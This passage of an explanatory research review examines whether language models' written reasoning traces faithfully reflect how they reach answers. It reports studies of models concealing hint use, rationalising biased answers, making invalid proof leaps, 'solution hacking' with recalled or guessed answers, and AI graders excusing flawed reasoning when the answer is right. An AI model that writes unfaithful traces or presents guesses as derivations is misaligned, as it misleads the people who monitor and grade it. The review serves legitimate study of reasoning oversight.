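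Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence of how faithful a model is when a hint helps it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds generally, reasoning traces are least informative when a shortcut leads to the right answer.

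Readers who see only the final response learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Outsiders can't run the full test on the leading companies' best models because the raw traces are private.

### Contradictory answers and leaps in proofs

A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of questions that must have opposite answers. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 of 200 times, in one case arguing correctly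 that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is not. It also answered no to the second question 126 of 200 times, in one case arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

Someone who read only the model's response about the river would see a correct answer and a valid argument. Its response to the second question shows that something else influenced it, since the same argument should have led it to answer yes. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute such pairs to the model being biased towards yes or no for questions with a certain wording, then justifying that answer.

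To rule out ordinary mistakes, they counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with limited thinking, on 0.04%.

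The wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and its written reasoning could then be faithful even if those facts are wrong. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, without changing its style of argument. But in a median of 18% of the pairs, it used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found traces of the bias in the models' internal states before the models began reasoning.

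The same study looked for illogical leaps in correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 and found that it failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

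Such leaps tended to recur, appearing in 65% of new solutions to problems with a confirmed leap, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Models with extended thinking made fewer of them. Still, the examples are stronger evidence of invalid reasoning than of unfaithfulness, because a model that guesses and then writes a weak proof may not have had a better argument to conceal.

### Altering the steps

If an answer depends on a step, then changing the step should affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this idea into a score for every step in a trace. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer at once, and measure how much its confidence in its original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step is *necessary*, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether it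 is *sufficient* to lead the model to the answer by itself. The score is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model calculates Ana's change as "3 × 4 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8" and then adds the check "12 + 8 = 20". If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check might lower the model's confidence in 8 only from 0.99 to 0.98, because those steps already give the answer. If the earlier steps are altered, a correct check might raise its confidence in 8 from 0.10 to 0.60. The score is the average of these two changes, ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. If the check had almost no effect on the model's confidence in either case, the score would be close to zero, and Zhao and colleagues would call the step decorative.

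They found many such steps in the revised version of their study, which includes models from 2026. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks like the one above. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

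A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the early steps of a long calculation may score near zero because the model can't yet work out the answer. Later steps did score higher on average. The deletion test has a similar weakness, since removing an early calculation has little effect if a later line still contains its result.

Other researchers alter a step and let the model continue. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school-level word problem, either correct or with one wrong calculation, and had them finish it. On 100 problems, the error reduced Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and GPT 5.2's from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 98% to 99%.

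In individual solutions, models responded to errors in the altered text in three ways. In a problem about buttons, GPT-4o-mini accepted that 42 + 14 = 54, took half, and gave 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the text stated that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then calculated 33 without mentioning the 89. GPT-4o-mini's wrong answer is the clearest sign that a model used the text, because the error carried through to the result.

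When a model recovers from an altered step in its reasoning trace, it may have read the step, noticed the mistake and repaired it, which would mean it used the trace to reach its answer. Or it may never have depended on the trace, perhaps because it had already reached the answer internally. The final answer is the same in both cases, but what the model writes after the alteration helps to distinguish them.

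Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide the most detailed evidence on this. They took reasoning traces from nine open-weight models on problems that all nine could solve, and altered each trace at five points. They tried seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia and a rewording of the trace up to that point. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. For most models and changes, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

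Much of this recovery looked like self-correction. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. After the invented fact, for instance, one model wrote that this was not quite right and went back to the problem. A wrong step also made the rest of the reasoning longer, adding 9% to 32% to the trace for eight of the nine models. These corrections would serve no purpose if the trace did not affect the answer.

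Rewording had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Most wrote much shorter traces, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the other changes, including the false ones. Adding "Wait" after a disruption made recovery more likely, by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated train of thought had replaced an early step. So both the content and the tone of the text affect what these models do next. This doesn't show that the trace is faithful, because a model can depend on its trace and still leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint.

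### Early confidence

If a model settles on its answer early in its trace, it can't be using the rest of the trace to find that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At points throughout each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal states. They interrupted the model and made it answer. They also showed the trace so far to a different model and asked whether the first model had committed to an answer.

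On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the answer near the beginning of the trace, well before a reader could have found it in the text. The answer changed little as the model kept writing. On graduate-level science questions, all three predictions began close to chance and improved through the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose differed by 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

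They also found that changes of direction and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the model's internal confidence shifted considerably. An "aha" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question. But the words didn't reliably appear at the moment its confidence changed.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used early confidence to detect shortcuts. They needed traces known to contain shortcuts, so they counted a trace as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed with a hint or a grading loophole in place but failed once they removed it. They created three such situations, shown here for mathematics.

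| Situation | Available shortcut | How the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | The prompt attributes the correct answer to a Stanford professor | Took out the hint and asked again |
| Implicit hint | In training and testing, the question's number is its answer | Took out the number and asked again |
| Biased reward | Training also rewards any answer divisible by 5 | Regraded the same answer properly |

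The test measures whether success depends on the shortcut, which isn't quite the same as whether the trace is faithful. A model that copied Ana's 8 from a hint would pass as faithful if it could also work out the 8 without one. A model that wrote that it was trusting the professor would count as taking a shortcut, even though its trace was faithful. On hard questions, a model may also fail the second time by bad luck. With the biased reward, the answers that expose a shortcut are wrong, so they aren't evidence about right answers with bad reasoning.

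The detector stops the model after each step and makes it begin its answer. It then looks at the probabilities p that the model gives to each possible next token and calculates

confidence = Σ p log p

This value is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. Four equally likely tokens give about −1.39, using natural logarithms. The detector combines the values from the whole trace, so the total is higher when the model is confident from the beginning than when its confidence builds gradually. The detector can be used without knowing the correct answer or what the shortcut might be.

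Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They report the probability that it gives a random shortcut trace a higher total than a random faithful one; guessing would score 0.5. On mathematics, the results ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and the detector did worst on the obvious hint from a professor for all three models. On questions about computer code, the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. GPT-4o, which read only the written traces, did worse than the detector in nearly every comparison. In mathematics, it scored 0.59 to 0.66 on F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, while the detector scored 0.73 to 0.95.

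These results come from difficult questions, where a small model has little legitimate basis for confidence at the start. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that the detector would struggle with easy questions, because large models often settle on an answer early when they can recall a fact. Early confidence shows that the trace did little to produce the answer, but not whether the answer came from a hint or from knowledge.

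### Useful but incomplete evidence

Barez and colleagues' requirements help separate these failures. A derivation written to fit a hint breaks the requirement that the answer depend on the steps, and it omits a critical cause. They consider such a trace actively misleading. They consider a trace partly useful if the model silently corrects an error in it, because the answer is right even though the written steps are not. They judge hidden shortcuts like the one for 36 + 59 less harshly, as a loss of detail rather than a falsehood. That seems too lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation, which described a procedure the model hadn't used.

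Researchers often overlook these distinctions. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% treated traces as the model's actual reasoning to support their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues still consider traces useful for communicating with models and monitoring them, but they ask researchers to test faithfulness separately and report the results alongside any claim that a trace explains a model's decision.

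Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that traces are more useful for casting doubt on answers than for confirming them. If a trace contains an illogical leap or cites a leaked answer key, a reader has good reason to distrust the result. A trace without such signs gives a weaker reason to trust the result, because a model influenced by a hint may write the same thing. Such a trace is stronger evidence on hard problems, where a model has to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, and weaker evidence if developers have penalised the model for what it writes in its traces.

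## How often do frontier models reach right answers by reasoning that experts reject?

The most direct way to find out is to have specialists read models' solutions and decide whether to accept them. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* for hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then used AI judges to extend the audit to more models. They assessed the solutions as written, so their results concern whether the reasoning is acceptable, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

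### What counts as solution hacking

Ren and colleagues define *solution hacking* as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut, so that the solution avoids the skill the problem tests. They apply three tests:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem tests. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- The shortcut avoids the skill instead of using it in another way. A solution can differ from the official one without being a hack.
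- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently. It may show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another.

| Technique | Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidates | The model recalls an answer, checks that it fits and never rules out others | Trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
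| Citing a formula | The model asserts the formula it should derive | The model applies an established theorem |
| Looking at cases | A few cases suggest a general rule | The cases cover every possibility, or a proof follows |
| Calculating numerically | A search replaces the expected derivation | The calculation checks a result already derived |
| Simplifying | The model silently drops a condition | The model justifies an approximation that the task allows |

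Two chemistry solutions show the difference. In one, a model asked to identify a metal salt used the data to derive an equation linking two unknown masses. It then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to exclude other candidates. Ren and colleagues accept this solution. In the other, the model recalled thallium sulphate and checked that it matched the required 81% metal content. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

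In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, then wrote "I've seen this", gave a parabola from memory and added two lines of justification. The answer was right, but the model had skipped the derivation that the problem was about.

### From expert labels to adjusted accuracy

Twenty-one experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one expert per solution. They classified 35.2% as hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an AI judge had already flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often these models hack.

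They used the labels to refine instructions for a panel of three AI judges, the same three models that wrote the solutions. The panel classified a solution as a hack if at least two judges voted that way. No model judged its own work, so both of the others had to call its solution a hack. The judges did not see the correct answers, which the researchers checked separately.

The panel then assessed 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The problems came from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. The main measure is *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of problems that a model answers correctly without solution hacking:

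adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the panel classified 21.0% of those answers as hacks. Excluding the hacks, its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
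| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers were hacks, meaning that experts rejected the reasoning behind them. Adjusting for hacks moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model included as a weak reference, had the highest rate. It solved only about one problem in ten, so its 44.1% is based on a few dozen correct answers.

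Ren and colleagues write that the hacked share of correct answers grows steeply as models get weaker. That holds for the two weakest models, but GPT-5.2, which was less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, had a slightly lower share. The pattern is clearer when wrong answers are included, because weaker models took shortcuts more often but gained less from them.

### Harder problems and newer models

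The study's comparison of difficulty levels measures how often models took a shortcut, including when they answered wrongly. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions. In mathematics, the share rose from 0.5% to 38.3% and then 41.3%. When only the strongest version of each model family was included, the overall figures for the two harder levels were 16.1% and 26.3%.

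Difficulty alone doesn't explain how often the panel flagged solutions. It flagged only 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, but they haven't tested whether this causes the difference.

They also compared successive versions of three model families on the same 289 problems. For each family, one AI judge from outside that family assessed every version. The judges differ in strictness, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

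| Family | Solutions flagged as hacks, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Newer versions mostly hacked less and were more accurate. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which hacked more and was less accurate than 4.7. This reversal appeared with every judge the researchers tried. The study does not include later models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether the improvement has continued.

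### Telling models not to hack

If models take shortcuts only for convenience, they should produce proper derivations more often when shortcuts are forbidden. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four sets of instructions. Each set allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Flagged as hacks | Adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
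|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one possible | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explain the grading rule, allow justified searches | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then mark each step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

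With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, and adjusted accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy came from answers the judges had considered hacks, and the rest from solutions they would have accepted. The three milder sets of instructions removed at least about half of the hacks and left adjusted accuracy almost unchanged.

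Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the hacked answers were to problems the models couldn't really solve, because blocking the shortcut led the models to refuse instead of deriving an answer. Results for individual models are more mixed. Under the strictest instructions, Gemini's adjusted accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 42.6%, while Claude's dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%. Claude was evidently declining many problems it could solve acceptably. On contest mathematics, adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when models had to prove that their answer was the only one possible, so some models could do better when asked.

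The fall in hacking may also be partly cosmetic, because instructions that demand derivations could lead a model to present a remembered fact as a derived one. Ren and colleagues examined the mistakes of an earlier version of the judge and found that it tended to reward text that looked like a derivation.

### How reliable are the labels?

The AI panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. The experts accepted about 65%, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them on about 65%. The panel missed 39% of the hacks the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they accepted. An earlier judge missed a hack when it accepted a model's claim to have checked that a number was prime. The expert found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

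Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 other solutions as hacks. That small margin depends on how common hacks are. If only 10% of a model's solutions were hacks and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 21% (0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90%). In practice, it must wrongly flag a smaller share of solutions to easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% in all. The researchers also adjusted an earlier judge's figures to account for how they had chosen the 300 solutions. For the three models whose solutions the experts had read, this raised the estimate in every subject, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The rates are therefore probably too low for those three models, but this is less certain for the other eight.

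Only one expert read each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Some of the panel's apparent errors may be cases on which experts would disagree.

### Sound or as intended?

The study's main example has a more basic problem. The question asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six consecutive primes with that product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the expected number theory. They say the search shows only that the candidate matches the given product.

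But matching the product is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. For example, to find three consecutive primes whose product is 105, one can take the cube root, about 4.7, and try the nearby primes 3, 5 and 7. Since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, no other answer needs ruling out. The model's solution is logically valid, and it does not meet the researchers' third criterion for a hack because it establishes the answer.

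Their simplest illustration, a model that solves a quadratic equation by trying values, has the same weakness. If the model finds that 2 and 3 both satisfy x² − 5x + 6 = 0, it has found every solution, because a quadratic equation has at most two. The reasoning is sound, though a teacher who wanted to see the quadratic formula might give no marks.

The label "hack" therefore covers both arguments that don't establish the answer and arguments that do so without the skill the problem tests. The study has no separate counts for the two, but its categories allow a rough estimate. Numerical search and enumeration, the methods most likely to establish the answer, made up 16% of the hacks in mathematics, 2% in physics and 6% in chemistry. Asserting a formula or guessing an answer was much more common, so most hacks probably left a gap in the argument. The categories are uncertain, however, because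 an earlier judge and the experts chose the same one for only 48% of the hacks that both had identified.

In another test, an AI checker that looked only for errors in individual steps flagged 85.3% of the hacked solutions with correct answers, which suggests that most of them also contained invalid steps. But it also flagged 53.0% of the accepted solutions for local slips. Many of those flags may have been wrong, but a solution can use the intended method and still contain an invalid step. Derivation-adjusted accuracy therefore does not measure valid reasoning, because it can exclude a sound solution and include a flawed one.

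"Human-valid" should mean sound, so the solution with six primes qualifies. Anyone can verify the factorisation by multiplying the factors and checking that each is prime. Whether a model used the intended skill is a separate question that matters for predicting how it will do on other problems. Taking the sixth root worked because the primes were close together. If they had been unrelated, the root would have given little indication of where to find them.

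### When the intended rule is the only standard

In some tasks, several rules fit the examples and logic doesn't determine which is right. Melanie Mitchell's group studied such tasks in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), using 480 visual puzzles from ConceptARC, a set built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their rules as well as solve the puzzles, and classified those rules by hand.

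In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received colours as numbers, and Claude's rule was to take the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. In the row 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. In the row 5, 2, 8, the middle value is 2 but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of how the colours were numbered.

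With text input and the ability to run code, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of those from Claude, came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the share was about 7%, although another 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People were also shown pictures, while the models were given numbers, and people might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had been given numbers too.

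The unintended rules fit every example, so Beger and colleagues do not call them incorrect, but they object that such rules are less likely to carry over to new cases. The labels in this audit are more reliable than those in the solution hacking audit, since pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of a sample. The models' stated rules also matched their answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

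With images, the results were reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so its accuracy on the grids underestimates its grasp of the rules.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for shortcuts without reading the models' reasoning. They studied CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question gives the chance of recovery with and without a drug, describes what else affects recovery, and asks whether the drug helps. Comparing the two chances isn't enough in general, because people who take the drug may have already been healthier. But in CLADDER's questions of this type, the comparison almost always gives the right answer.

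The researchers removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which formal causal reasoning needs to determine the answer. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These models didn't need to reason about causes to do well, and they may have learned the patterns from published CLADDER questions. The experiment doesn't prove that they ignored the information when they had it. A model might reason properly about the full question and use the simple comparison only when information is missing.

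### Checking every step of an inequality

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' reasoning was sound, whatever method they used. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems whose answers a program can check. A simple example is to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model might try a = b = 1, which gives C ≤ 2, then a = 1 and b = 4, which gives C ≤ 2.5, and conclude that C is 2. The answer is right, but two examples can't prove a claim about all positive numbers. A proof would use the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative.

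Four AI judges each checked for one kind of flaw: generalising from examples, leaving logical gaps, approximating where exact values are needed, and miscalculating. A solution counted as fully correct only if its answer was right and it passed all four checks. The problems required only an answer, but the researchers told the models to solve them with rigorous steps.

On average, the 29 models in the original study got 43.0% of answers right, but only 5.0% of their solutions were fully correct. Logical gaps appeared in 85.0% of solutions, and generalisations from examples in 59.7%. The contrast was greatest for Grok 3 mini, which got 71.5% of answers right but had only 6.0% of solutions fully correct.

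Later 2025 models did better, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of right answers that failed at least one step check.

| Model | Right answer | Fully correct | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% |
| o3, longer limit | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
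| GPT-5, longer limit | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |

Grok 4 had the highest answer accuracy of these four models, but nearly nine in ten of its solutions with right answers had a flaw. GPT-5's share of fully correct solutions fell to 28.0% when the length limit was about 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000. In February 2026, the leaderboard listed no models from that year, so these results shouldn't be read as describing current systems.

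These figures are higher than most of those for solution hacking, partly because a single flaw of any of the four kinds was enough to fail a solution. The judges also made mistakes. Sheng and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.93 against human labels, but that average includes a perfect score for the judge that only checked answers. The four judges that checked steps averaged about 0.91, and the one for miscalculations was right only 71% of the time. A careful human reader might accept some of the solutions the judges rejected.

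### Expert grading of proofs

Human graders avoid some of these problems, and olympiad questions that ask for a proof have no separate answer for a model to guess. Results on these questions have changed quickly. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%. Later that year, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reported expert grades for 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The best model scored 6 or more out of 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems.

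By the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the strongest models were writing complete proofs. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems. A proof earned 7 points only if it was complete, and none if it lacked an essential step. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. Weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen attempts.

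The contest's official graders also marked a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models and described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. AI judges had credited both proofs that the official graders rejected.

Proof scores don't directly measure how often right answers come with bad reasoning, because a low score may only mean that the model didn't find a solution. Comparing them with answer scores from other tests can also mislead. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 proved 18.1% of research-level statements in theoretical computer science, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 4.5%. Both score 100% on the answers to the 2026 AIME, a school competition. The difference is mainly because the TCSAlgBench problems are much harder, so it doesn't show that the models'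 AIME solutions were unsound.

Experts who review research-level proofs also have to decide how much imperfection to accept. Scientific American reported on a 2026 trial in which paid specialists spent two days at Harvard reviewing AI proofs of research problems. They considered a proof basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, a standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. This standard is close to what "human-valid" means in practice, and it is more lenient than failing a solution for one slip.

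In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) retired their competition benchmarks, including the 2026 USA olympiad, because models were scoring close to the maximum and might have seen the problems in training. They now use questions from new research papers. On the October 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 90.4% of the final answers correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 79.8%. On a separate set of theorems that required a formal proof in Lean, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%. Again, the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and writing in Lean adds difficulty.

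The same researchers found a marked change in how openly models admit that they lack a proof. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements, it did not claim success in any of 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. On the August set of research questions, it also presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses.

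## Can people and AI graders tell valid reasoning from invalid?

A program can check a maze search or a Lean proof, but most other figures for valid reasoning, and most process rewards, come from a grader, either a person or another model. If a grader approves any solution that ends in the right answer, its reasoning scores only measure accuracy, and a developer who trains on them is using an outcome reward without knowing it. The right answer is itself a spurious feature for a grader, because it usually accompanies sound reasoning but doesn't make the reasoning sound.

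### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether graders rely on this cue. They took sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and made the reasoning invalid while keeping the answer. The resulting 1,001 solutions form the VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") data set. The solutions contain four kinds of flaw in roughly equal numbers, illustrated here with a problem in which Ana pays for three 4-euro notebooks with a 20-euro note.

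| Flaw | What the researchers did | In Ana's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the question | The question no longer gives the price, but the solution still uses 4 euros |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | "20 − 12 = 8. 3 × 4 = 12." |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step | "3 × 4 = 12, so she gets 8 euros." |
| Circular argument | Had a model write a solution that assumes its answer | "The change must be 8, because 8 is the amount that makes the payment correct." |

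There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each. One paired right answers with sound reasoning, and the other paired wrong answers with flawed reasoning. A grader that only checked answers would do well on both controls and badly on VAIR.

Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless reasoning. Sun and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less, so a grader had to notice a flaw but not agree on how serious it was.

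| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problems | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Judging sound solutions with right answers | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Judging flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Judging flawed solutions with right answers (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, correctly judged 25.2% of the solutions in VAIR. GPT-5 correctly judged 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, 83.4%. GPT-5 therefore gave full marks to almost half of the flawed solutions, although it could solve nearly all the problems itself. Most models recognised circular arguments, but many failed to notice shuffled steps, and all did poorly at spotting missing ones. The models wrote more text when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems, so lack of effort doesn't explain these errors.

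### Why a right answer hides a flaw

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to *answer confirmation bias*. A model can work out the answer itself, and when a solution reaches the same answer, the model is more likely to accept its reasoning too. They looked for this bias in the graders' traces, in the models' internal activity, and in the effects of interfering with that activity.

One of the traces concerns a problem that asks how many trucks Jeff has if he owns 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The normal method is to write t + 2t = 60, which gives t = 20. The circular solution instead cited two nonexistent principles, the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the "Law of Categorical Consistency", and declared that the number had to be 20. According to the summary of its trace, GPT-6 Astra set out to evaluate this solution step by step. It described the student's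 explanation as equivalent to t + 2t = 60, solved that equation, and confirmed that 20 + 40 = 60. It treated the invented principles as a matter of style and gave the solution a score of 3.

Sun and colleagues call this "forced rationalization", meaning the grader notices something odd and then finds an excuse for it. They point out that the student never wrote the equation, but the student did describe 20 as the value that, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", which is close to the equation in words. A lenient teacher might accept that as a check of the answer, and a check is enough when only one answer is possible. Full marks are still too generous for a solution that relies on two made-up laws.

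Another model classified the traces across the whole data set. Graders often overlooked or excused a flaw when the solution had the right answer, but rarely excused one when the answer was wrong. The classification is rough because it matched human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 100 traces and used summaries for closed models.

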